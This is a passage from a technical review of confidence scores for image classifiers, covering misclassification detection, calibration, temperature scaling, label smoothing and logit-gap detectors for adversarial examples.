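Tests from 2025 and 2026 also give little reason to replace MSP with entropy or the sum of squares. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Yan and Weng measured an AUROC of 0.8644 for MSP and 0.8641 for DOCTOR, which uses the sum of squares. DOCTOR led by about 0.004 on CIFAR-100, but it had a tuned temperature and MSP did not. MSP with a tuned temperature did slightly better than either. The learned pair weights of Dadalto and colleagues scored below MSP on all five combinations of network and dataset, and reached only 0.801 on ImageNet, which has by far the most pairs to learn.

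In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 19 existing scores on images unlike the training data, including blurred and noisy photographs, drawings and unusually difficult examples. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions across 77 such test sets.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
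| DOCTOR (sum of squares) | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| GEN | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| Highest logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |

GEN had beaten MSP at recognising out-of-distribution images, but it did worse than MSP at detecting misclassifications on all three networks. The tasks differ because an unusual image isn't always misclassified. If a network correctly classifies a badly blurred image of a dog, a score that flags the image as unusual raises a false alarm.

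Neither study tested the logit margin, but Shin and Kim tested fDBD, which scores an image by its distance to the decision boundaries in the network's feature space. It did worse than MSP by 0.02 to 0.04 on these three networks and better by about 0.01 on two CIFAR-100 networks. This is weak evidence about the logit margin, because fDBD computes its distances differently and because Cattelan and Silva found large gains from the logit margin on other versions of ConvNeXt and EfficientNet-B4. In their 2026 review, Kalita and Singh also conclude that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones and that post-hoc repairs can often fix the weaknesses of MSP.

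On this evidence, an operator with a few hundred labelled images should compare MSP with the logit margin and the repaired score, and switch only if one of them clearly ranks errors better. Switching is most likely to help with recent networks that seldom give a p1 near one. Without labelled images the choice is harder, but the logit margin is a reasonable default for such networks, and MSP for the others. Little evidence supports replacing MSP with entropy or the sum of squares to find wrong labels. None of these comparisons included the top-k spread. The results for the margin or the logit margin apply to it at k = 2, and those for the sum of squares apply at k = K if it is computed from probabilities. Its performance at values of k in between is unknown.

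### One threshold in numbers

The ResNet-18 that *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. MSP and entropy separated these errors from correct predictions almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.9230 and 0.9233, about the same as MSP had achieved on this dataset ten years earlier. *ShiftGuard* then used 1,000 labelled images held out from training to set an entropy threshold, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions, with a safety margin for the small sample.

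The system accepted 84.82% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong. In whole images, this gives:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 8,308 | 174 | 8,482 |
| Passed on to a person | 984 | 534 | 1,518 |
| All | 9,292 | 708 | 10,000 |

The threshold caught three quarters of the errors, and a person would have to check about 2.8 images for each error found. Checking 1,518 images at random would have found only about 107 errors. A score that combined MSP and entropy with the image's distance from typical examples in the network's feature space did worse. It flagged 1,939 images and still missed 178 errors.

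Whether this threshold is a good choice depends on how bad an accepted error is compared with a manual check. If one accepted error is as bad as 20 checks, accepting a prediction has an expected loss of 20·(1 − p1) checks. This exceeds one check when p1 is below 0.95, so 0.95 would be the best threshold on MSP. The calculation assumes that p1 is an accurate probability. If it isn't, the operator can count accepted errors and checks on labelled images at several thresholds and choose the one with the lowest total loss.

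### Errors made with high confidence

The 174 accepted errors matter most in operation because nobody will look at them again. Yan and Weng examined how well different scores find such errors by keeping only predictions with p1 above a cutoff and then raising the cutoff. The AUROC of every score fell as the cutoff rose. It fell least for their own measure, the distance in pixels to the nearest change of label.

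Part of this fall comes from removing the easy cases. Suppose four right predictions have p1 values of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92, and three wrong ones have 0.96, 0.60 and 0.50. The right prediction has the higher p1 in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Above a cutoff of 0.9, the only error left is the one at 0.96. Two of the four right predictions have a higher p1 than this error, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. A high AUROC on a whole test set is therefore weak evidence that p1 can detect errors among the most confident predictions. Developers of a system that already sets aside uncertain images should measure error detection separately on the predictions that remain.

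Shin and Kim argue that MSP has a structural blind spot for such errors. ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 internal features, and MSP condenses them into one number. Small changes to the features in 767 of 768 independent directions leave that number almost unchanged. The same is true of any single smooth score, so the argument doesn't show that another score would find more errors. Shin and Kim tested whether MSP would improve if they added a measure of how unusual an image's features are for its predicted class, after removing the directions in which features vary most. This raised the average AUROC by 0.001 on ViT-B/16 and by 0.009 on EfficientNet-B4. The added measure can't help when the features are entirely typical of the wrong class, as they might be for the dog that looks like a cat.

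### Distance to the class average

Another way to use all the probabilities is to compare them with the usual output for the predicted class. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) average the probabilities of all correctly classified training images in each class to get a list of mean probabilities, called the class centroid. For a new image, they measure the straight-line distance between its probabilities and the centroid of the predicted class, and answer "unknown" if the distance exceeds a threshold.

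With a small network on MNIST, tightening the distance threshold from 0.8 to 0.05 raised the ratio of right to wrong predictions from 64:1 to 632:1, but the share of images the system classified fell to about 92%. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 197:1 to 536:1, and the system still classified almost 99% of images. The image counts match the sizes of the training sets, which suggests that the ratios were measured on training images and may well be lower on new ones. The paper doesn't compare the distance with maximum softmax probability (MSP).

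Some algebra suggests that the two would behave much alike. In a well-trained network, the centroid lies close to the point where the predicted class has probability 1 and all others have zero. If it lay exactly there, the distance would be

d = √( (1 − p1)² + p2² + … + pK² ) = √(1 − 2·p1 + g),

where g is again the sum of squares. The formula gives 0.141 for output A in the earlier example and 0.105 for output B. The distance thus breaks their tie in p1 in favour of B, as the margin does. But p1 largely determines the result. With ten classes, d always lies between 1.05 and 1.41 times 1 − p1. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore accept every image with p1 above 0.965 and reject every image with p1 below 0.953, and the other probabilities would matter only in the narrow range between. Real centroids lie slightly inside this corner, which moves the limits somewhat and differently for each class.

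The distance also fails to detect confident errors. When Sikar and colleagues gave the digit classifier 2,860 handwritten letters, for which no answer could be right, 39% fell within 0.05 of a digit's centroid. Confident errors also affect the paper's strictest threshold, the smallest distance of any misclassified training image from the centroid of its class. One error with typical probabilities can bring that threshold close to zero, and the system would then answer "unknown" for nearly every image it assigns to the class.

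## Calibration of the highest probabilities

The threshold of 0.95 calculated above, which assumes that an error is as bad as 20 manual checks, is the best one only if p1 is accurate. If 10% of the predictions made at 0.95 are wrong instead of 5%, accepting them does twice as much harm as expected. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the predictions it makes at 0.7 are right. Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score to rank errors well.

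### Calibration of the top value, each class and each rank

A classifier's probabilities can be accurate for the top class and inaccurate for the others. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi et al., 2020) therefore defines several versions of calibration. Each condition in the table must hold for every probability v.

| What is calibrated | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
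| Top value | When p1 = v, the top class is right with frequency v | At p1 = 0.8, the label is right 80% of the time |
| Each class | When class i has probability v, the image belongs to class i with frequency v | Of the images with 0.2 for horse, 20% show a horse |
| r-th ranked value | When the r-th highest probability is v, that class is right with frequency v | At p2 = 0.3, the runner-up is the true class 30% of the time |
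| Top r together | When p1 to pr add up to v, the true class is among the top r with frequency v | If p1 + p2 = 0.95, one of the two is right 95% of the time |

Full calibration is stricter than the four conditions in the table and implies all of them. It requires that, among all images with the same complete output, the frequency of each class matches its predicted probability. If this holds for every complete output, the frequencies and probabilities also match when averaged over a group of outputs, such as those with the same p1.

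Calibration of the top value doesn't imply calibration of the other probabilities. Suppose a classifier always gives its three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in some order. The top class is right 70% of the time, the runner-up 5% and the third class 25%. The top value is perfectly calibrated, but p2 is four times the rate at which the runner-up is right. Calibration of the top value can also hide differences between classes. If predictions made at 0.8 are right 90% of the time for cats and 70% for dogs, and both labels are equally common among them, the average is still 80%.

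Most studies report calibration only for the highest probability. That is enough for setting a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but the margin and the top-k spread also use lower-ranked probabilities. Gupta and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example where lower-ranked probabilities matter in themselves, since a doctor may need a reliable probability for an unlikely disease.

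### Expected calibration error

No test set contains enough images with a p1 of exactly 0.8 to check the condition directly. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins by p1 and compare the average p1 in each bin with the share of right predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = (n₁/n)·|acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/n)·|acc_M − conf_M|.

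Here n is the number of images, n₁ the number in the first of M bins, acc₁ the share of them that the classifier labels correctly and conf₁ their average p1. An invented example with 1,000 images and three bins:

| Range of p1 | Images | Average p1 | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

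The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.065. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, 0.10. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recommends this measure for high-risk uses.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 500 images have a p1 of 0.6 and another 500 have 0.8, and the classifier is right on 70% of each group. With a separate bin for each group the ECE is 0.1, but with one bin for both it is zero, because the underconfidence in the first group cancels the overconfidence in the second. Bins of equal width work poorly when most top probabilities are above 0.9, since one bin then contains most of the images. Some researchers instead use bins with equal numbers of images and call the result the adaptive calibration error.

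Gupta and colleagues measure calibration without bins. They sort the images by p1, keep running totals of p1 and of correct predictions, and divide the largest gap between the totals by the number of images. For a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 92.4%, the result was 5.5%. If p1 was too high throughout, as their plots suggest, its average was about 97.9%.

All these measures also depend on which label counts as correct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume a single true label for every image, even where human annotators disagree. For example, six out of ten people might call each photograph in a blurred set a cat, while four call it a dog. If the dataset records the majority label, a classifier that answers "cat" at 0.99 every time looks almost perfectly calibrated, although 0.6 would better reflect how people label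 the photographs. For such images, the second-highest probability contains information that the usual calibration tests don't measure.

### Why a calibrated score can be useless

A classifier that is right 80% of the time could attach a confidence of 0.8 to every prediction. This score is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an operator no reason to check one image rather than another. Yona and colleagues use a standard decomposition to separate the two properties. Let r be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, c the confidence, and t the share of right predictions among all images with the same c. Then

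average of (r − c)² = variance of r − variance of t + average of (t − c)².

The last term is the calibration error, here with squared gaps. The variance of t is the sharpness, which is high when the score divides the images into groups with very different accuracy. The variance of r depends only on the classifier's accuracy. (Yona and colleagues print the formula with errors in place of right predictions, which would suit a measure of doubt rather than confidence.)

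The table applies the formula to 1,000 predictions, of which 800 are right. The score in the second row splits them into two halves, one with 475 right predictions and the other with 325. The third row uses the same halves but assigns them different numbers.

| Score | Calibration error | Sharpness | Average of (r − c)² | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 for every image | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.50 |
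| 0.95 for one half, 0.65 for the other | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.73 |
| 1.00 for one half, 0.90 for the other | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.1700 | 0.73 |

The badly calibrated score in the last row has a higher squared error than the constant score, but it separates right from wrong predictions much better. Anyone with labelled images could recalibrate it by replacing 1.00 with 0.95 and 0.90 with 0.65. Recalibration can't make the constant score separate right from wrong predictions, because that score contains no information about which predictions are wrong.

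A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a method has improved a classifier's output. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of repair methods in almost 2,000 experiments and judged them by the change in the Brier score, which also gets worse when a method discards useful differences between probabilities. Methods that sort probabilities into bins and give every image in a bin the same value did well on ECE but often gave a worse Brier score than no repair.

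### Temperature scaling

The most widely used correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits of every image by the same temperature T. A temperature above 1 lowers p1, which suits a classifier whose top probabilities are too high, while one below 1 raises it. Guo and colleagues choose the T that minimises the log loss on held-out labelled images, which takes a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Matrix scaling, a much more flexible method, learns a weight for every pair of classes. On CIFAR-100 it had to learn about 10,000 weights from 5,000 images, and the ECE rose to 25.5%.

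Dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted label and the ranking of the classes within an image stay the same. The ranking of different images by MSP can change. Consider two outputs, C and D, from a classifier with three classes:

| Output | Probabilities at T = 1 | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0.600, 0.400, almost 0 | 0.600 | 0.551 |
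| D | 0.650, 0.175, 0.175 | 0.650 | 0.491 |

D has the higher MSP at T = 1 and C at T = 2. The reason is that p1 depends on the ratio of each other class to the top class:

p1 = 1 / (1 + p2/p1 + p3/p1 + …).

Temperature scaling raises every ratio between class probabilities to the power 1/T. In C, the only ratio large enough to matter grows from 0.67 to 0.82 at T = 2. In D, both ratios grow from 0.27 to 0.52, and their sum rises from 0.54 to 1.04. High temperatures therefore lower p1 most for outputs with many weak alternatives. The order of C and D by p1 reverses at a temperature of about 1.3, which is well within the range that calibration might require.

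*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which changing the temperature T changes the order of three images ranked by maximum softmax probability (MSP). One image, with probabilities at T = 1 of 0.4 for one class and 0.2 for each of three others, has the second-highest MSP at that temperature, the highest at T = 0.3 and the lowest at T = 3. With only two classes, temperature cannot change the order, because the MSP at a given temperature depends only on the logit margin, the difference between the two highest logits. Ranking the three images by logit margin instead of MSP also gives the same order at every temperature.

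Berta and colleagues cite a general result that no adjustment to a classifier's output can add information about the true class. Temperature scaling can still improve the ranking by MSP, because MSP uses only the highest probability, and the temperature changes how much the lower-ranked classes affect it. The improvement is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling consistently reduced the ECE but left the quality of the ranking about the same. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking much more. A temperature chosen to improve the ranking, as in the tests by Cattelan and Silva, may not give calibrated probabilities.

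Newer methods calibrate better than temperature scaling. In Berta and colleagues' 20 experiments on image datasets, the best was structured matrix scaling, which learns as many weights as ordinary matrix scaling but penalises large ones according to the numbers of images and classes. On average, it beat about 95% of the competing methods, while the uncalibrated output beat fewer than 20%. But methods that treat classes differently can change the predicted label. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which two such methods, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling, consistently made confidence worse at separating right from wrong predictions. A method can improve the probabilities as a whole and still make MSP a worse guide to errors, so developers should measure both effects.

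### Calibrating a margin

The margin between the top two class probabilities does not determine how often a prediction is right. For a fully calibrated classifier, a margin of 0.2 means that the top class is right 20 percentage points more often than the runner-up. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give this margin, as do 0.4 and 0.2, but the prediction is right 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second.

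Calibrating a margin means learning from labelled images how often predictions with that margin are right. The simplest method divides the margins into ranges and counts the correct predictions in each. If 124 of 200 held-out predictions with margins between 0.1 and 0.3 were right, a new prediction in this range gets a confidence of 0.62. Isotonic regression also assigns one confidence to each range, but it chooses the ranges from the data and never lets confidence fall as the margin rises. Both methods give all images in a range the same confidence, so an operator can no longer use confidence to rank those images.

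Platt scaling avoids ties by fitting a smooth curve. For a logit margin m, it gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·m + b))),

where a and b are the values that minimise the log loss on held-out predictions. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the cat photograph with a logit margin of 1.5 would get a confidence of 0.80. As long as a is positive, the ranking of images stays exactly the same. With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives p1/(p1 + p2), the probability of the top class if the answer must be one of the top two. Predicting right or wrong from a margin is a problem with two outcomes, and for two-class problems Berta and colleagues found smooth curves of this kind to be among the best methods. It is better to fit the curve to logits, since fitting it directly to probabilities sometimes made the results worse than with no repair.

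Yona and colleagues skipped this step and treated MSP, the margin, the three-class margin and entropy (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) as if each were a probability of being right. Their text classifiers predicted the star rating, from one to five, of Amazon reviews by people whose reviews were not in the training data. They used three training methods, two of them designed to handle such differences between training and test data, and chose a separate temperature for each statistic to minimise that statistic's calibration error. The table gives the adaptive calibration error, averaged over three training runs. The paper doesn't give a unit for the values, so they can only be compared with one another.

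| Training method | Temperature scaling | MSP | Margin | Three-class margin | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | no | 10.71 | 10.70 | 7.58 | 2.70 |
| Standard | yes | 1.99 | 10.38 | 5.53 | 1.42 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | no | 17.08 | 12.76 | 12.99 | 8.30 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 2.71 | 7.23 | 4.17 | 2.06 |
| Group robust optimisation | no | 5.73 | 15.86 | 7.29 | 4.87 |
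| Group robust optimisation | yes | 1.92 | 13.79 | 6.54 | 2.56 |

Before scaling, entropy had the lowest error with every training method. This may partly be because entropy can give a lower confidence than MSP, which would often be closer to the accuracy of an overconfident classifier. For example, with five classes, an output of 0.9 and 0.1 gives an entropy-based confidence of 0.80 and an MSP of 0.90. After scaling, the gap between MSP and entropy was small, and MSP had the lower error in one of the three cases.

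The margin remained badly calibrated because no temperature can turn it into a probability of being right. When the top two classes tie, the margin is zero at any temperature, although the prediction may be right nearly half the time. A curve fitted to convert margins into probabilities could correct this, so the high calibration errors in the table don't mean that the margin is worse at detecting wrong predictions.

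Sharpness is more informative about that, and after scaling, entropy was sharper than MSP with all three training methods. This is some evidence in favour of entropy for text classifiers on unfamiliar writers, but it doesn't carry over to images, where entropy has mostly ranked errors no better than MSP.

### Overconfidence and saturation

A classifier is overconfident when its top probabilities are higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2017, when they found an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10% for most of the networks they tested. On CIFAR-100, an older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for the far more accurate ResNet-110. ECE grew with the depth and width of the network and fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

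Their explanation starts with the training loss. Once a network labels almost every training image correctly, further training can reduce the log loss only by pushing p1 closer to one. The network's predicted labels may still improve while its probabilities get worse. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images rose.

Continued training can also push p1 so close to one that statistics based on probabilities hardly differ between images, a state called saturation. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured saturation in three classifiers in *ADS-C*, a study on preventing people from copying a classifier through its published probabilities.

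| Dataset and network | Median p1 | Logit margin: 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Images with logit margin below 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | above 0.99999 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.9996 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.994 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the logit margin is 6.6 higher at the 90th percentile than at the median, but p1 is less than one millionth higher. The top-5 spread is equally uninformative, since it is almost exactly 0.4, its maximum, for at least half of the images, even though their logits differ greatly.

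Saturation changes the ranking by MSP only when rounding creates ties. Software usually stores probabilities with about seven significant digits, so p1 rounds to exactly 1 when the logit margin exceeds about 17. At least a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images would then share the same MSP. Ranking images by the logit margin avoids these ties. So does adding up the probabilities of the other classes instead of subtracting p1 from 1, because software can store very small numbers accurately. An operator who sees only p1 rounded to two or three decimals can't recover the lost differences.

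A high p1 alone does not prove overconfidence. If a classifier were right on 99.999% of the CIFAR-10 images with a p1 of 0.99999, those probabilities would be calibrated despite being saturated. Ullah and Khojasteh describe their classifiers as severely overconfident, but the measurements in the table don't compare confidence with accuracy.

Pearce and colleagues attribute some of the differences between images to the length of their feature vectors. Each logit is a weighted sum of the image's internal features, so doubling the length of the feature vector doubles every logit, apart from small constant terms, and has the same effect as halving the temperature. Unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, which lowers their p1 and helps explain why MSP can recognise some of them. Temperature scaling can't remove these differences because it applies the same T to every image.

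The lower-ranked probabilities may also be unreliable because a service has deliberately distorted them. Ullah and Khojasteh propose a defence that makes a model harder to copy by distorting the probabilities the service returns while keeping the top label. Users of such a service would have no sound basis for interpreting the margin or p2.

### Newer classifiers and label smoothing

Strong pretrained classifiers can be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, so its average p1 was only about 0.77 if it was underconfident at every confidence level. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older transformer.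 Ullah and Khojasteh suggest instead that strong pretrained classifiers are especially prone to overconfidence, because their pretrained Tiny-ImageNet network was more saturated than their CIFAR-100 network despite having twice as many classes. Their three networks are little evidence for such a rule, and *Beyond Overconfidence* made a broader comparison.

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but training methods that discourage high probabilities are a plausible cause. One of them is label smoothing, the training with softened labels that Cattelan and Silva suspected. With a smoothing level α of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target probability is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Label smoothing can correct overconfidence, but Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective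 Classification* that more smoothing worsened the ranking of right and wrong predictions. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet several times and varied only the smoothing level. When they required an error rate of 1% among accepted predictions, the networks trained with smoothing could accept almost none.

At first this seems odd, because smoothing lowers the target for every image in the same way. If a network matched its targets perfectly, the ranking would not change. Xia and colleagues locate the problem in the images that the network has not learned well. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit equal to

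α·(q − 1/K),

where q is the true probability of the top class. For a prediction that is certainly right, q is 1 and the push is about 0.1 in the example above. For one that is certainly wrong, q is 0 and the push almost disappears. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence mainly where the network is right, which brings right and wrong predictions closer together.

This helps explain why Cattelan and Silva found the worst rankings among networks with moderate top probabilities, and why dividing the logits by a norm often repaired them. Xia and colleagues report that many of the accurate networks with poor rankings in earlier comparisons had been trained with label smoothing. In their tests, normalising the logits recovered most of the lost ranking quality. Temperature scaling can correct such a network's average confidence, but it divides the logits of right and wrong predictions by the same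 number.

### Calibration on shifted data

A temperature chosen on one collection of images may not suit another. Blur, noise or a new camera usually reduces accuracy more than confidence, which makes an overconfident classifier more overconfident. The same shift can bring an underconfident classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy. Hekler and colleagues observed both effects on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. The ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent ones.

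An underconfident classifier can happen to be well calibrated on images where its accuracy has fallen, but recalibration can remove this advantage. Correcting the underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which raises p1 on every image, including those where accuracy has fallen. Suppose a classifier has an average p1 of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.86 on clean images, and an average p1 of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.70 on blurred ones. A temperature that raises the average p1 to 0.86 on clean images might raise it to 0.78 on blurred ones. The gap between average p1 and accuracy on blurred images would then grow from 0.02 to 0.08.

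Hekler and colleagues found this pattern for EVA on artificially corrupted photographs. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. For ConvNeXt, recalibration improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. Recalibration improved the older ResNet and vision transformer on both collections, but their ECE remained higher than that of the recent networks.

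These results may not hold outside everyday photographs. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to four kinds of medical images, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than the transformers. On corrupted skin images, every network's calibration error rose along with its error rate, including that of the recent networks that had been resistant to this on ImageNet. The researchers attribute that resistance to extensive pretraining on similar photographs rather than to the networks' design.

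An operator who expects new conditions should therefore check calibration on labelled images from those conditions before reusing an old temperature. This check covers only ordinary images, and an attacker can still change the confidence of individual predictions without changing the predicted class.

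## Detecting attacks from the gap between the top classes

Several researchers have used the gap between the top two classes to look for adversarial examples as well as ordinary errors. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. An attacker makes the smallest change that gives the image a wrong label.
2. The altered image therefore stops just past the boundary between two classes.
3. Near that boundary, the top two logits are almost equal.
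4. Untouched images seldom have top logits this close together.

If all four hold, a small gap is good evidence of an attack. The original cat photograph has logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for fox. Suppose an attacker alters it until the classifier labels it "dog". The label changes as soon as the dog logit exceeds the cat logit, perhaps at 3.26 against 3.25. If the attacker stops there, the logit margin is 0.01 instead of 1.5, and p1 falls from 0.786 to 0.48.

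Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, argued that attacks that stop when the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50% are easy to spot, because untouched images usually have a higher top probability. To test an attack designed to evade detection, they required the class probabilities of attacked CIFAR-10 images to be a typical distance from the uniform distribution (a score that ranks images as entropy does). The attack still succeeded 83% of the time, but the L2 size of the change to the image rose from 0.43 to 1.38. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), lists the method among those that attackers have circumvented.

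Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, turned the argument into an inequality. It requires a limit on how fast the logits can change. A network has the Lipschitz constant L if changing an image by an L2 distance d never moves its list of logits by a distance of more than L·d. If a change of size d gives the image a new label, then

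logit margin after the attack ≤ √2·L·d − logit margin before the attack.

This holds because the attack has to erase the old class's lead over the new one and then build up the new class's lead, so it must change the difference between their logits by at least the sum of the two margins. That difference can change by at most √2 times the distance that the whole list of logits moves, and that distance is at most L·d.

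For the cat photograph and a network with L = 10, a change of size 0.2 could produce a margin of at most 2.83 − 1.5 = 1.33. A change of size 0.5 could produce a margin of up to 5.57, and the network might then look much more certain about the attacked image than about the original. The inequality therefore guarantees a small gap only if the attacker's budget is small given the network's sensitivity. The known bounds on L for ordinary pretrained networks are too large to be useful.

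### A fixed threshold on the gap

The simplest detector of this kind, from 2021, subtracts the second-highest class score from the highest and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold. In one example, a handwritten 8 scored 14.1 for class "8" before the attack. Afterward, it scored 8.417 for "7" and 8.411 for "8". Probabilities can't exceed one, so these scores behave as logits, and the detector applies a threshold to the logit margin.

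The method's designers tested it on a small convolutional network for MNIST and a VGG19 for CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they used the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to make 1,000 targeted examples, which aim for a wrong class chosen in advance, and 1,000 untargeted ones.

| Images | MNIST: mean gap | MNIST: detected | CIFAR-10: mean gap | CIFAR-10: detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 10.641 | | 1.623 | |
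| Untargeted attack | 0.0119 | 99.05% | 0.131 | 94.7% |
| Targeted attack | 0.0068 | 99.9% | 0.082 | 95.8% |

The designers also say the mean gap of untouched MNIST images is more than 90 times that of the untargeted examples and nearly 200 times that of the targeted ones. The means in the table give ratios of about 890 and 1,560, so some of these numbers must be wrong. Either way, the attacked images have much smaller gaps.

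The detection rates are probably somewhat too high, because the designers picked the best threshold on the same images they used to measure detection. They also used different thresholds for targeted and untargeted attacks (0.10 and 0.25 in one test), although a defender wouldn't know which kind to expect.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier but not the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret offers little protection, because anyone with the classifier can measure the gaps of ordinary images and aim for a typical gap. On this CIFAR-10 network, a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ (the required lead in logits) set to 1.6 would give an attacked image about the same gap as the average untouched one. The designers accept that a higher κ would get past the threshold. They argue that people or other detectors would then notice the larger change to the image,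 but they measured only attacks that stopped close to the decision boundary.

They also combined the threshold with a noise check, which raises an alarm if a little random noise changes the label. On MNIST the noise check alone caught about 65% of attacks, and the two together caught 99.5% of untargeted and 99.9% of targeted ones. The combination doesn't solve the problem of a higher κ, since both checks work best when the image lies close to a boundary.

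### Detectors trained on the top logits

*HOLMES* (Wen, 2024) describes a 2020 system that learns the pattern from examples instead of using a fixed threshold. Wen first compared the logits of untouched images with those of images attacked with Carlini-Wagner L2 and FGSM. The highest logit was below 10 for most attacked images and between 10 and 70 for untouched ones. Attacked images also had a lower logit variance, which is the top-k spread taken over all classes.

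HOLMES consists of several detectors, small neural networks that use an image's logits to classify it as attacked or not. For ImageNet, three detectors use the top 20, 40 and 60 logits respectively. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, one detector uses the top 8 logits, another uses the top 9, and the third is a set of ten networks, one for each predicted class. Wen trained the detectors on correctly classified images and on attacked copies, again made with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and FGSM.

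An operator can choose how many detectors must flag an input before the system raises an alarm. The last column of the table gives the detection rate for targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks on ImageNet.

| Alarm if | False alarms, MNIST | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, ImageNet | Detected, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any detector objects | 3.17% | 15.95% | 26.6% | 99.91% |
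| a majority objects | 1.64% | 9.19% | 7.4% | 98.02% |
| all detectors object | 0.78% | 4.96% | 2.4% | 94.82% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the majority rule caught at least 99% of the examples from every attack. Three of the attacks were new to the detectors: the L0 and L∞ forms of Carlini-Wagner, and JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time until the label changes. All three look for a small change that is just enough to fool the classifier, so they tend to produce the same near-ties as the attack used in training. The results are therefore limited evidence for Wen's claim that HOLMES can recognise unknown attacks, and Wen did not test PGD.

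The false alarm rates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were measured largely on images the classifier had trained on. This matters most for CIFAR-10, where the classifier was right on 99.74% of its training images but only 77.96% of test images. Networks usually separate the top logits more widely on images they have trained on, so new images would probably cause more false alarms than the table shows. The detectors' training set also contained no unattacked images that the classifier got wrong, so the detectors could not learn how an ordinary error differs from an attack.

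### How many alarms are real

The value of a 98% detection rate with 7.4% false alarms depends on how common attacks are. If HOLMES examines 100,000 ImageNet photographs and one in 1,000 is an attack, there are 100 attacks and 99,900 untouched images.

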